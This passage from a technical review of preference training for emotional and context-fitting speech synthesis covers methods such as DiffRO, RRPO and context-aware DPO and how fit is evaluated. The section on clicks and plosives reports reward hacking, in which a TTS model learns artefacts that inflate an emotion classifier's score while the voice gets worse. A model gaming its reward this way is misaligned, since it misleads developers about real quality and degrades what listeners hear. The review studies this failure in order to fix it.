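Both methods compare finished takes. Diffusion models, which turn noise into speech over many steps, also allow comparisons along the way. Earlier methods applied the preference between two finished takes to every step that led to them, although a good take can pass through poor intermediate states. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Emotion-Aligned Generation in Diffusion Text to Speech Models via Preference-Guided Optimization*, introduced a method called EASPO that makes a new comparison at each step it trains on. The model draws four candidates for the next state, and a scorer that can assess emotion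 in noisy speech picks the best and the worst as a pair. Generation then continues from one of the four at random, so the scorer's favourites do not determine the whole path. The loss for each pair is

$$\big(\beta_t\,\Delta\rho - \Delta s\big)^2$$

Here Δρ is the difference between the two candidates' log-ratios, Δs is the difference between their scores, and β<sub>t</sub> is a weight that depends on the step. The DPO loss always falls a little more as training pushes a pair further apart. This loss reaches zero once the weighted difference in log-ratios equals the difference in scores, so two candidates with nearly equal scores need only a small change.

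Twenty raters gave EASPO 3.94 out of 5 for naturalness and 4.28 for emotion, compared with 3.63 and 3.71 for CosyVoice2. They correctly identified the requested emotion in 85.8% of EASPO's clips and 82.1% of CosyVoice2's. The scorer was trained on pairs in which the recording with the target label was preferred, so here too "better" meant matching the label.

Several of the same researchers returned to the problem in October 2026 with *Emo-BPO* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2026), which trains one network on the requested emotion and another on a competing one. At each step of generation, it amplifies the first network's prediction and subtracts part of the second's, which steers the speech away from the competing emotion. Thirty listeners, still choosing among the five ESD emotions, named the right one in 79% of its clips and 68% of CosyVoice2's. CosyVoice2 scored 82% in the EASPO study, so such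 figures mean little outside their own experiment.

### Rewards that reach individual tokens

DPO and GRPO make a whole take more or less likely. *Differentiable Reward Optimization for LLM based TTS system* (Gao, Du and Zhang, 2025) introduced DiffRO, which instead calculates how the probabilities of each token should change to raise the reward. *CosyVoice 3* (2025) uses DiffRO with emotion recognition among its rewards.

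The reward model takes speech tokens directly as input. For a requested emotion *E*, the reward is the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to *E*. Raising that probability from 0.5 to 0.9, for example, raises the reward from about −0.69 to −0.11. A second reward, based on whether the words can be recovered from the speech, discourages the system from expressing the emotion at the expense of the text.

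To trace the reward back to the TTS model, every step in between has to be smooth. Choosing a token is not, because a tiny change in the probabilities either leaves the choice as it was or switches it to a different token. DiffRO gets around this with a technique called Gumbel-Softmax, which replaces the choice with a weighted blend of all the tokens:

$$w_k = \frac{\exp\big((\log p_k + g_k)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\log p_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}$$

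In this formula, *p<sub>k</sub>* is the probability of token *k*, *g<sub>k</sub>* is random noise, and τ is a temperature. The noise is distributed so that choosing the token with the largest log *p<sub>k</sub>* + *g<sub>k</sub>* is equivalent to sampling a token according to the probabilities. When τ is low, nearly all of the weight falls on that token, but the weights still vary smoothly with the probabilities, so gradients from the reward model can pass back through them to the TTS model.

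Gao, Du and Zhang tested happy, sad and angry speech in Chinese and English, and accuracy rose in all six conditions. For sad Chinese speech, it rose from 52% to 76%. They measured accuracy with emotion2vec, the same classifier that had labelled the emotions in the reward model's training data. A TTS model could therefore also score well by exploiting emotion2vec's mistakes, and the researchers report no listening test that could show whether this happened.

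*On the Emotion Understanding of Synthesized Speech* (Ge, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives good reason to worry about those mistakes. The researchers trained emotion2vec on human recordings and tested it on TESS, a set of recordings in seven emotions. It was right for 99.64% of the human clips. They then synthesized the same sentences and kept only clips whose emotion human annotators could clearly hear. On these, accuracy fell to 15.31%, close to the roughly 14% expected from guessing among seven emotions. When the classifier was trained on synthesized speech instead, it was right for 91.84% of synthetic clips and 15.00% of human ones. It seems to have learned features that go with emotion in the kind of audio it was trained on but not in the other.

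The failure was less complete in the DiffRO test, where emotion2vec recognised the emotion in 52% to 92% of the original CosyVoice2 clips, depending on the emotion and language. But a classifier that can miss an emotion people plainly hear may also report one they do not hear.

A token-based reward can also differ from what listeners hear. As a test, Gao, Du and Zhang trained the model to produce speech with a quality score of 2 out of 5. The reward model scored the resulting tokens at 2.20, but an audio-based predictor gave the finished sound 3.77, close to the untrained model's 3.84. The decoder had learned from clean speech and removed most of the noise.

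### Clicks and harsh consonants

When the decoder does not remove such noise, the listener hears it. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) found in *RRPO* that a DiffRO-trained model had learned to make unnatural mouth clicks and harsh plosives, the bursts of air in sounds such as *p*, *t* and *k*. These noises raised the emotion score but made the speech worse.

According to the researchers, a reward model trained in the standard way picks up accidental cues along with real ones, so certain noises raise its confidence that the speech is, for example, angry. DiffRO favors the changes to the tokens that raise this confidence fastest. In their account, the model learns the click first because a click is a small, local change, whereas convincing anger requires coordinated pitch, loudness and timing across the sentence. The reward goes up, which strengthens the habit, and the emotion score does not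 measure the damage to the voice.

Twenty native Mandarin speakers rated 50 utterances, ten for each of five emotions, from DiffRO and three other systems. All the fine-tuning used 10,000 recordings of one male speaker. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| System | Emotion (1–5) | Naturalness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice2 | 3.27 ± 0.09 | 3.65 ± 0.06 |
| With supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | 3.52 ± 0.06 | 3.72 ± 0.07 |
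| With DiffRO | 3.65 ± 0.11 | 3.61 ± 0.13 |
| With RRPO | 3.78 ± 0.08 | 3.81 ± 0.09 |

DiffRO scored higher than SFT on emotion and lower on naturalness, as one would expect from reward hacking. The difference in naturalness is only 0.11 and the intervals overlap, although Wang and colleagues call it substantial. The ratings alone would be weak evidence of reward hacking, so the argument also depends on the clicks and plosives, which the paper describes but does not count.

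RRPO keeps DiffRO's training method and repairs the reward model in three ways:

- Label smoothing makes the reward model less certain. Instead of learning that a clip is 100% angry, it learns a target of 92% angry and 2% for each of the other four emotions, so extreme confidence no longer pays.
- Energy-adaptive mixup lays part of one clip over another and splits the label between their emotions according to the length and loudness of the added part. A brief noise should then shift the prediction only a little.
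- Adversarial training finds the small change to the model's internal representation of a clip that would do most to mislead it, and trains it to give the right answer anyway.

The repaired reward model recognised emotions better on all three test sets, with the largest gain, from 64.4% to 81.7%, on the Chinese part of ESD. RRPO also scored 0.20 higher than DiffRO on naturalness. It is less clear that the three repairs caused these gains. The repaired model also learned from the 10,000 hand-labelled recordings, whereas the original had learned emotions from emotion2vec's labels. Listeners did not rate a system whose reward model had the human labels but none of the repairs.

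*HPRO* (Nie, Xing and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem, which is that strengthening the emotion can make the words less clear. Its reward model splits the speech into two streams. The content stream learns to predict the transcript and is shielded from other training signals so that it doesn't pick up prosody. The style stream learns to predict the emotion of the whole sentence and, word by word, how pleasant, energetic and dominant the voice sounds. Training starts with rewards for short frames of speech, then adds rewards for words and finally a reward for the sentence's emotion.

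The full system got 4.02% of words wrong. That rose to 13.61% without the content rewards and fell to 3.80% without the emotion rewards, so the two aims do conflict. HPRO's advantage over DiffRO is harder to judge because the researchers had no official DiffRO code and simulated it within their own system. The simulated version got 4.35% of words wrong and scored 0.662 on emotion similarity, close to HPRO's 0.672. Eighteen listeners rated HPRO highest of five systems for naturalness, at 4.17, and second for emotion, at 3.65, behind IndexTTS2 at 3.69.

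For the emotion score, these listeners judged whether the emotion was consistent with the sentence's content. That is closer to judging fit than naming an emotion from a list is, but it doesn't account for context outside the sentence, such as the biopsy in the appointment example.

### Laughs and sighs on request

DiffRO's emotion reward also taught the model to laugh, sob and breathe audibly. In one of the paper's examples, the model laughs during a sentence about a quiet new library. Gao, Du and Zhang present these sounds as an intriguing discovery, and they are intriguing as a way to convey emotion. However, the reward does not depend on whether anyone would laugh while saying that sentence.

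*Preference Optimization for Non-Verbal Vocalization Synthesis* (Li, Xu and colleagues, August 2026) examines this kind of sound more closely. Its texts contain tags for 18 sounds, including laughter, coughs and sighs. A specialised speech recogniser transcribes the words and non-verbal sounds in each take, and the reward signal is an error rate across both. Tag errors can count for more than word errors. If the appointment line began with a sigh tag and the model left out the sigh, a word-based version of this measure would give an error rate of one in seven, or 14%, with tags and words weighted equally. If tags counted ten times as much as words, the rate would be 10 in 16, or 63%.

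The model produced eight takes of every text, and the researchers paired the ones with the lowest and highest error rates for DPO. On texts with one tag, errors in the non-verbal sounds fell from 32.8% to 21.3%. But a second pass through the data raised the overall error rate from 2.6% to 31.3%, and using human recordings as the preferred examples raised it to 93.4%.

Listeners noticed little of the gain. Eleven volunteers compared a preference-trained version whose reward also included predicted quality with a fine-tuned model that had no preference training. They judged the two tied 68.6% of the time on whether the requested sounds were present and correct, favouring the preference-trained model in 17.4% of judgements and the other in 14.0%. The two were nearly level on overall naturalness, at 34.5% and 34.9%. An automatic judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had given models trained this way clearly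 higher naturalness scores.

The volunteers also rated how natural the laughs and sighs sounded and whether the words were right. Nobody judged whether a laugh or sigh belonged in the sentence, because the tag had already specified it. A clear, lifelike sigh before "Your appointment is confirmed for Tuesday" would get a perfect score from the recogniser, but it might convince the biopsy patient that the results were bad.

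### A perfect performance of the wrong emotion

Every method in this section leaves a gap between emotion accuracy and fit. Emotion accuracy depends on a recording and a label, while fit also depends on the listener, their situation and what has already been said. Suppose the clinic's system requests "happy" for every confirmation. A model that performs the label perfectly gets the same full score for speaking cheerfully to the biopsy patient as to the dental patient. More training to follow labels would not help, because the model would also perform the wrong labels more reliably.

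The opposite error can also occur. If the label is "sad" and the model speaks gently but with restraint, listeners may call the result neutral and give it a lower score, even though it could suit this patient better, who has had no bad news.

However, the label need not come from a fixed setting. In a cascade, the language model could choose it from the conversation and the patient's file. If it chose well, emotion accuracy would be the right goal for the second stage.

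Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) built such a planner in *Self-EmoQ*. Before the system writes its reply, the planner reads the conversation and picks one of seven to ten emotions to guide both the wording and the voice. Part of its reward is for choosing the emotion labelled in the dataset. The rest comes from GPT-4o, which scores whether the emotion suits the conversation, follows plausibly from earlier emotions and matches the purpose of the reply. The planner earned more reward than every alternative on four datasets, though on three its lead over the next best method was only 0.01 or 0.02.

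The dataset labels record what a speaker felt, which may not be what a listener needed to hear. In one of the paper's examples, from the sitcom *Friends*, Chandler admits that he should not have kissed Joey's girlfriend, and the correct emotion for Joey's answer is "mad". That is right for Joey, but a clinic would not want its phone line to learn to answer upset callers angrily.

In *Conversation Context-aware Direct Preference Optimization for Style-Controlled Speech Synthesis*, Kojima, Fujita and colleagues (2025) describe a Japanese TTS model that needs no explicit label when in use. It takes up to five earlier turns as text and sets its delivery directly from them. For DPO they made 300 pairs, in which the preferred speech had the emotion from the dataset and the rejected speech had another emotion picked at random. This treated every other emotion as inappropriate, even one that might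 have suited the conversation. A classifier's accuracy rose from 48% to 67%, but on only 20 test samples, so roughly four clips account for the change. Scores from 33 human raters barely changed, with naturalness going from 2.50 to 2.56 and similarity to the style of the real speech from 3.05 to 3.06.

These are problems with the training data, and better data could reduce them. Other researchers train dialogue models on rewards that take the user's emotion into account. But even an ideal planner would have difficulty describing the right delivery in one word. The biopsy patient probably needs a voice that is calm, attentive and a little warm, and neither "neutral" nor "sad" describes that. The label "sad" also doesn't specify whether the voice should sound sad itself or concerned for someone who is sad. Nor does a single label specify where in the sentence to slow down or pause.

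Instead of a single label, a planner could write a fuller instruction, such as "calm and unhurried, friendly but not cheerful, no sign of bad news". Some TTS systems already accept instructions like this, which avoid much of the problem with single labels. Training could then reward the voice for following the instruction. But it would give full reward even if the instruction was wrong for the patient, so someone would have to judge the instruction too. They would also have to listen to the result, because several takes could follow the same instruction and only some of them might reassure a person waiting for a diagnosis.

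## What it means for a delivery to fit its context

Contextual appropriateness, or fit for short, is a preference between deliveries that depends on the context: who is listening, what situation they are in and what the two sides have said so far. Of two takes of the same words, the one that fits better is the one that people would choose for this listener in this situation. If *x* now stands for the words alone and *c* for the context, the Bradley–Terry model becomes:

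$$P(A \text{ beats } B \mid x, c) = \sigma\big(r(x,c,A) - r(x,c,B)\big)$$

Some preferences are about general quality and hold in every context. Almost everyone would choose a clean recording over one with a hiss, whatever the call is about. A preference is about fit when it changes with the context. For example, listeners might choose one delivery for a call to a dental patient and another for a call to a biopsy patient.

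### How fit differs from similar qualities

Researchers use the word "naturalness" in two senses. Pandey, Le Maguer and Harte (2025), in *What is Naturalness?*, argue that it covers both human-likeness and appropriateness, and that human-likeness alone is not enough. *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?* (2026) has listeners rate how human-like a clip sounds under one instruction, and how natural it sounds as native speech or as non-native speech under two others. A clip with a strong accent could score low as native speech but high as non-native speech. In this report, naturalness means human-likeness only.

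Speech can be natural in that sense without suiting its purpose. Wang and Székely (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Speech Synthesis from a Large Discrete Token-based Speech Language Model*, compared Bark, a model that predicts speech tokens, with an older kind of TTS system. On sentences from books, one of Bark's voices beat the older system on naturalness, by 3.34 to 2.86 out of 5. When other listeners saw the preceding sentence and rated how suitable the speech was, the two scored about the same, at 2.64 and 2.75. The Bark voice adds an "um" or a similar filler about once every two sentences. People do this in conversation but rarely when they read a book aloud, which may explain why the advantage disappeared.

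Speech can match the requested emotion and still not fit its context, as with the clinic that requests "happy" for every call. *PromptTTSD* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2027) gives the example of a cheerful delivery in a conversation about bereavement.

A system could mirror the user's emotion without using labels, and this often works for good news. *Social and Emotional Etiquette of Chatbots* (2020) reports that users like a chatbot to echo their happiness, but that when they feel bad they want attention and meaningful support more than an echo. If a frightened caller speaks fast and high, a voice that does the same could make the fear worse, and a steady voice would probably fit better. *How Should Voice Assistants Deal With Users' Emotions?* (2022) points out that even a system that detects emotion reliably still needs a way to choose how to react.

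General liking is a listener's preference for a voice or manner across situations. A caller might like a lively voice enough to choose it for her bank, her hotel and her takeaway order, but still find it painful if a funeral home used it to confirm a date.

### What happens when developers pool the votes

Suppose a developer collects comparisons between a bright and a subdued take of one line. Nine-tenths of them come from everyday contexts, where listeners prefer the bright take 70% of the time. The other tenth come from bereavement, where listeners prefer it 10% of the time. Over the whole dataset, the bright take wins 64% of comparisons:

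$$0.9 \times 0.70 + 0.1 \times 0.10 = 0.64$$

These figures are invented, but what DPO would do with them follows from the formulas that Rafailov and colleagues derived. At the optimum, the odds of a bright take equal its starting odds times the raters' odds of preferring it, raised to the power 1/β:

$$\frac{\pi(\text{bright})}{\pi(\text{subdued})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{bright})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{subdued})} \times \left(\frac{P}{1-P}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

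If the two takes start out equally likely and β is 0.5, the preference odds are squared. A model trained without the context learns from the pooled preference. Its odds of a bright take are (0.64/0.36)<sup>2</sup>, or about 3.16, so it speaks brightly 76% of the time to everyone. A model given the context learns a separate preference for each context. In bereavement, its odds of a bright take are (0.10/0.90)<sup>2</sup>, or 1 to 81, so it speaks brightly about 1% of the time.

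| | Everyday contexts | Bereavement |
|---|---|---|
| Listeners who prefer the bright take | 70% | 10% |
| Bright speech after training without context | 76% | 76% |
| Bright speech after training with context | 84% | 1% |

Both models learned from the same votes. The raters knew the context each time, and the developer may even have written it down beside every vote. None of this helps a model that does not receive the context as input, because such a model has only one margin *m* between the two log-ratios and has to use it everywhere. If *p*(*c*) is the share of the data from context *c*, and *P<sub>c</sub>* is the preference for the bright take there, the average DPO loss is:

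$$-\sum_c p(c)\big[P_c \log\sigma(\beta m) + (1-P_c)\log\sigma(-\beta m)\big] = -\big[\bar P \log\sigma(\beta m) + (1-\bar P)\log\sigma(-\beta m)\big]$$

Here *P̄* is the pooled preference, 0.64. The right-hand side no longer contains the separate preferences, so any two datasets with the same pooled preference train the same model. More careful raters could make each *P<sub>c</sub>* more accurate, but the model would still learn only their average.

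Collecting more bereavement data would help bereaved callers but make the voice less suitable for others. If half of the comparisons came from bereavement, the bright take would win 40% of all comparisons, and the model would speak brightly 31% of the time. Everyday callers, most of whom prefer the bright take, would then usually hear the subdued one. A developer could train a separate model for each context, but the system would then have to identify the context of each call to send it to the right model.

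Sometimes the words reveal the context. A model that reads "We are so sorry for your loss" can infer a good deal about the listener without other input. But a line such as "Your appointment is confirmed for Tuesday" reads the same in different situations, so the model needs other input to tell them apart.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that influences raters' choices but is missing from the model's input. It proves that a reward fitted with the Bradley–Terry model ranks outputs by their chance of beating the alternatives, averaged over all hidden contexts. Voting theorists call this rule the Borda count. With only two takes, it ranks them by their pooled win rate.

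The rule accounts for how often people prefer a take but not how much the difference matters to them. Suppose the bright take is worth 1 point more than the subdued one to the average everyday listener, but 20 points less to the average bereaved listener. The average difference across all listeners is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1, which favours the subdued take, even though most votes go to the bright one. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a reward fitted to such point scores by least squares would recover that average. However, raters would have to score takes on a consistent scale, which is harder than comparing two takes.

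The same researchers propose learning a spread of possible scores for each output instead of a single number. A developer who saw a wide spread would know that the votes on the appointment line conflict, but not which callers want which take.

In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tested how much context helps models choose between two written answers. Each pair of answers in their dataset comes with two contexts that favor different answers. For example, a request for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza comes either from a student in a nutrition class or from one entering a business competition. Without the context, the nine models in the study picked the right answer 49–52% of the time, about the same as guessing. With a short description of the situation, the eight models not trained on this dataset were right 63–81%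 of the time.

A deployed system often has to infer the context, for instance from a patient's file. Pitis and colleagues show that the error in its estimated preference then has two possible sources:

$$|\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}| \;\le\; |\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c| + |\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}|$$

Δ is the difference in reward between two outputs, a hat marks an estimate, *c* is the true context and *ĉ* is the system's guess. In the example above, the true difference between the bright and subdued takes in bereavement is log(0.10/0.90), or about −2.2. A reward model given the correct context that estimated −1.7 would be off by 0.5. If the system also mistook the call for an everyday one, the estimate would be about +0.85. That would add 2.55 to the error, about five times the 0.5 that came from misjudging the voice.

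### Evidence that the question and the context change what listeners choose

*Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (Girard, D'Avirro et al., 2026) showed how much listeners' choices depend on the question they are asked. The study used 120 turns that actors had improvised as customer-service representatives, in fields from banking to healthcare. Six commercial TTS systems spoke the same words, each in eight voices, over a simulated phone line. The 654 listeners heard the customer's previous turn, then two versions of the reply. Half chose the agent that sounded more like a real person, and the others answered "Which agent would you prefer to talk to?"

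When listeners compared a synthetic version with the actor's own recording, they chose the synthetic one in 19% of human-likeness trials but in 36% of preference trials. They chose the most preferred system, Cartesia's, over the actors in 49% of preference trials, even though they could usually tell which version sounded more human.

The systems' ranking changed as well. The table gives each system's chance of beating an average system, for the four whose position moved.

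| System | Sounds more like a person | Would prefer to talk to |
|---|---|---|
| Rime | 68% | 49% |
| Deepgram | 55% | 40% |
| ElevenLabs | 51% | 61% |
| Google | 33% | 49% |

The change for ElevenLabs could be chance, but the other three changes were statistically significant. They can't all be explained by listeners answering the preference question less consistently. That alone would have moved every system closer to 50%, which could explain the results for Rime and Google, but Deepgram went from above average to below it. A statistical test across all the systems also ruled out this explanation.

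None of the three automatic naturalness scores the researchers tested predicted which agent people wanted to talk to. One of the three was UTMOS, which Tian and colleagues had used to rank training pairs. Clips with higher UTMOS scores were less likely to win on human-likeness, and the human actors scored below every TTS system on all three measures. In this setting, a developer who trained on UTMOS rankings would not have been optimizing for human-likeness or for an agent people wanted to talk to.

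The study does not show that context changes preferences, because both groups heard the same customer turns and only the question differed. Listeners could also prefer an agent for reasons other than fit. Their choices varied about three-quarters as much between voices of a single system as between systems, so they probably chose partly by which voices they liked. With all kinds of calls pooled together, listeners on average preferred to talk to agents who spoke faster, paused less between clauses and varied their pitch more. The bright take is similar, and a model that learned this preference as a general rule could sound hurried and careless to the biopsy patient.

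Other researchers did vary the context, most simply by changing what the voice is for. In *Assessing the impact of contextual framing on subjective TTS quality* (2024), Edlund, Tånnander and colleagues asked people to rate four voices for use in a household robot, as a replacement for a child's own voice, in fiction audiobooks and in long informative texts. Each voice's ratings depended significantly on the task and on how the researchers presented it.

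Woszczyk, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Is Natural Always Appropriate?*, had 150 listeners rate clips from five TTS systems on how human they sounded and how well they suited five uses. Sentences that sounded more human tended to suit an actor (correlation 0.47), a spontaneous speaker (0.40) and a reader (0.38) better. Human-likeness had almost no correlation with suitability for an animated character (0.08) and a negative correlation with suitability for an AI assistant (−0.44). Listeners also rated clips with a wide pitch range or a very positive tone as less suitable for the assistant.

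These results support measuring naturalness and fit separately, but the figure for assistants needs careful interpretation because the researchers replaced the word "appropriate" with "convincing" after pilot studies. A slightly robotic voice may be convincing as an AI assistant because it sounds like the assistants people already know, yet a patient with a question about a biopsy might not want to hear it.

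A question can determine which word of its answer should carry the emphasis. *Location, Location* (Gutierrez, Oplustil-Gallegos and Lai, 2021) tested two speech systems, FastPitch and Ophelia, on such answers, including "No, John bought the cookies". On unrelated audiobook sentences, listeners rated FastPitch's intonation higher, by 3.61 to 3.29. On the answers, they rated Ophelia's higher, by 3.54 to 3.38. Neither difference was significant by the study's standard, but listeners also clicked on the words that sounded wrong, and on that measure Ophelia did significantly better on the answers. FastPitch's more varied intonation sometimes stressed words that the question had already supplied. A rule that always prefers the take with the most pitch variation, like the one Liu and colleagues used, could therefore select takes that stress the wrong words.

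Lameris, Kirkland and colleagues (2023), in *Situating Speech Synthesis*, asked how suitable two voices were for a robot that explains the rules of a game. Ratings changed when listeners received context, but did not differ significantly between those given a description of the situation and those given the preceding sentence.

*Crossing the uncanny valley of conversational voice* (Iribe and Kumar, 2025) reports tests at the voice company Sesame in which listeners compared generated speech with human recordings of the same lines. Without context, listeners had no clear preference when asked which version felt more like human speech. When they were given the previous 90 seconds of conversation and asked which version was the more appropriate continuation, they consistently chose the human recording. This fits the idea that isolated clips hide a weakness in delivery. But the second test changed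 the question as well as the context, and Girard and colleagues' results show that changing the question alone can change the outcome. Separating the two effects would have required asking both questions with and without the conversation.

In *Contextual Interactive Evaluation of TTS Models in Dialogue Systems* (2024), Wang, Székely and Gustafson at KTH in Stockholm had 21 participants play a spoken animal-guessing game with a system that used a different TTS model in each of three sessions. One model adapted to the game, becoming faster, higher-pitched and more enthusiastic after a run of correct guesses and calmer after wrong ones. Participants clearly preferred it when interviewed afterwards. Their answers to questionnaires after each session differed little between the voices, even on whether the prosody was appropriate, so a developer who relied on the questionnaires would have missed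 the preference.

The participants may have liked the adapted voice because it responded to the game, or just because it was livelier and more conversational than the others. A fourth voice that expressed the same range of moods at the wrong moments would have helped tell these explanations apart.

Yang and colleagues measured fit directly by showing raters a dialogue, playing them one synthesized line from it and asking them to score how well the speech matched the scenario, from 1 to 5. Their system averaged 3.06, or 3.52 when GPT-5 first read the dialogue and wrote a description of how to say each line. This is encouraging for the kind of planner discussed earlier, which turns a conversation into an instruction for the voice. However, the researchers' examples of good fit were energetic game commentary and a sorrowful farewell, which both call for a strong delivery. Raters could therefore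 also have given higher scores if the descriptions made every line more expressive.

### The context-swap test

A context-swap test can separate fit from general quality. Raters judge the same recording in its own context and in a different one. Because the sound is identical both times, any difference in the scores has to come from the context. Some contexts may lower the scores of everything that raters hear in them, so the test needs at least two takes, each judged in both contexts. If *s*(*y*, *c*) is the average score of take *y* in context *c*, the swap effect is:

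$$\big[s(A,1) - s(B,1)\big] - \big[s(A,2) - s(B,2)\big]$$

The following invented scores show how this would work for the appointment line.

| | Dental cleaning | Biopsy results |
|---|---|---|
| Bright take | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| Subdued take | 3.4 | 3.8 |

The bright take scores 1.0 higher than the subdued take for the dental patient and 1.2 lower for the biopsy patient, which gives a swap effect of 2.2. Comparing only the average scores of the two takes, 3.5 and 3.6, would miss almost all of this. If a hiss in the subdued recording lowered its score by half a point in both contexts, its average would fall but the swap effect would still be 2.2.

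In *CONCSS*, Deng, Xue and colleagues (2023) ran a related test by swapping the model's context. CONCSS is a Chinese TTS system that takes the preceding dialogue as input. Part of its training teaches the dialogue encoder to give similar codes to shorter and longer stretches of one conversation, and different codes to unrelated conversations, including some by the same speaker. The researchers had several systems speak each line twice, once with the real dialogue as input and once with an unrelated one. Listeners rated naturalness from 1 to 5, paying particular attention to whether the prosody suited the dialogue.

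An older system scored 3.44 with the real dialogue and 3.39 with the unrelated one, so it seems to have made little use of either. One version of CONCSS scored 3.96 and 3.31, a gap of 0.65, so its delivery clearly depended on the dialogue it received. It is less certain that the gap measures fit, because the two versions of a line were different recordings, and the one with the unrelated dialogue may have sounded worse in any setting. That recording was also further from the original speaker's by an automatic measure.

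A full context-swap test would also play each recording after the other dialogue. The words have to suit both contexts, as those of the appointment line do, so the dialogues can't be paired at random. A reply about dinner plans makes no sense after a question about trains. Using different raters for the two contexts also helps, since someone who hears the same clip twice may guess the test's purpose and answer accordingly.

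The test works for whole models too. A developer has the model generate one take for the dental context and another for the biopsy context, then has raters judge each take in both contexts. If context doesn't affect the model's delivery, the two takes will sound much alike and the swap effect will be close to zero, however natural the voice. A model that speaks every line gently would score near zero, even if raters who heard only the biopsy call would have praised it.

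### Five conditions for success

Preference training could teach a model to fit its delivery to the context only if five things were true.

Listeners have to agree to some extent about what fits. In Woszczyk and colleagues' study, agreement was 0.2 for synthetic speech and 0.44 for human recordings, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Gutierrez and colleagues' listeners agreed about as little on which words had the wrong intonation. Some of this disagreement may arise because people who hear an isolated sentence can each imagine a different situation. For text, Pitis and colleagues cite agreement of around 65% on ordinary comparisons. When they supplied a context, participants chose the intended answer at least 95% of the time, although the researchers had designed the examples to be easy. Any disagreement that remains once the context is clear probably reflects real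 differences between people. Some bereaved callers may want warmth, while others may want to get through the call quickly, so the context would have to include what the caller wants.

Second, the raters' preferences have to match those of the person addressed. Most listeners in these studies overheard a conversation in which they had no stake. The players in the KTH game are an exception, but they risked only a wrong guess about an animal. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe an invented college-advice chatbot whose users mostly come from well-off families. These users' votes teach it to say less about grants for poorer students, who most need that advice. Raters who have never waited for a biopsy result could similarly outvote those who have, and hiring more raters without that experience would only give a more precise measure of the wrong group's preferences.

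Third, a model has to be able to learn the reward from audio and context together. This applies to DPO too, because it fits a reward implicitly. Supplying the context is not always enough. Pitis and colleagues told models to look for bad examples and rate poor answers higher, but on one dataset a small Llama 3 model still favoured the normally better answer 86.5% of the time. Training a reward model on pairs whose preference reverses with the context raised its accuracy on new pairs with a described situation from 75% to 96%. Speech pairs could follow the same design, with the bright take preferred for one caller and rejected for another. Unlike a text model, a speech model would also have to hear the difference between the takes.

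Fourth, the speech model has to receive the context, use it and be able to produce the delivery that fits. When Wang and Székely prompted Bark with the previous line, the speech did not become clearly more suitable. The older system in Deng and colleagues' test also received the dialogue and hardly responded to it. The model's range matters too, because DPO mainly shifts probability among takes that the model can already produce. In the bereavement example, training multiplied the odds of a subdued take by 81. If the model had produced such a take only once in a thousand tries before training, it would still do so only about 7.5% of the time afterward, even with the right context and preferences. A developer would first have to teach it the subdued delivery, for example by fine-tuning on recordings.

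Fifth, optimization has to improve fit itself, not just a trait that usually accompanies it. If slow, low speech wins most of the bereavement comparisons, a reward model may learn to score it highly on every call. Training would then make the voice slower and lower for the dental patient too. This would look like a success in a listening test limited to bereavement calls. A developer could catch the problem by running the context-swap test before and after training, with listeners who did not label the data. Bright speech should become rare in bereavement calls but stay common in everyday ones. If it becomes rare in both, the model has only learned to sound subdued regardless of context.

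## Dialogue models trained to suit their tone to the user

Spoken dialogue models hear the user, which gives them part of the context that a TTS system usually lacks. Several research groups have tried to train these models to use that context, with rewards that depend on the user and not just on a requested emotion. How well these rewards measure whether a reply's tone suits the user depends on what information they use and on who decided which replies were right.

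### The same sentence in two tones

In *ParaS2S*, Yang, Tu and colleagues (2025) built a test from sentences whose words reveal little about the speaker, such as "The city is planning to build a new mall near my house." A happy speaker and an angry one could both say this, but they need different answers. A good model might cheerfully tell the happy speaker that the new shops sound exciting, and ask the angry one what worries them about the plan.

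A language model wrote the sentences, then checked that the words were neutral, that both tones were plausible, and that the tone mattered for the answer. "Who is the president of the US?" fails the last check. Text-to-speech systems spoke each sentence in both tones, and three annotators kept only the clips with the right words and tone. There are 300 sentences each for emotion, sarcasm, age and gender. The researchers added 1,490 lines from IEMOCAP and MELD, two collections of acted dialogue.

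As in a context-swap test, the user's words stay the same while the context changes. A model that answers both speakers alike will often get 5 points for one reply and 1 for the other, an average of 3. The seven existing dialogue models in the study averaged between 2.35 and 3.55. A cascade that transcribed the user's words and ignored the voice got 3.18. Unlike a full swap test, nobody scores the same reply in both contexts, and the reply's words can change along with its tone.

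The simplest judge for such a test would be an audio model that listens to both sides and gives a score. Yang and colleagues found that these models tended to guess the tone from the words, so their own judge turns the sound into text first:

1. A speech recogniser transcribes the user and the reply.
2. Classifiers label the user's emotion, sarcasm, age and gender.
3. Another model describes the tone of the reply in words, such as "reassuring" or "apologetic".
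4. GPT-4.1 reads all of this and gives a score from 1 to 5, following a written guideline.

The researchers trained the classifiers on recordings of the same words in different styles, so that only the voice could reveal the right label. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with those of three human experts, compared with 0.62 for an audio model that processed the audio directly. The judge's correlation was 0.78 when it used the user's true labels instead of the classifiers' predictions. The experts came from the group that wrote the guideline, so these figures partly measure how well the judge applies the experts' own rules.

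The judge seems to score mainly the words. When it had the user's true labels and only a transcript of the reply, the correlation was 0.76. Adding the description of the tone raised it by only 0.02. In another comparison, four TTS systems spoke the same well-written replies. The experts' average scores ranged from 3.97 for the least suitable voice to 4.47 for the most suitable. The judge put the four systems in the same order, but its scores differed by only 0.19.

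### From the judge to a trained model

This chain of models was too slow to score every reply during reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues instead used it to score 320,000 replies in advance, then fine-tuned a single audio model to predict those scores from the recordings of the user and the reply. This reward model outputs one digit from 1 to 5, so a difference in tone affects training only if it changes the digit.

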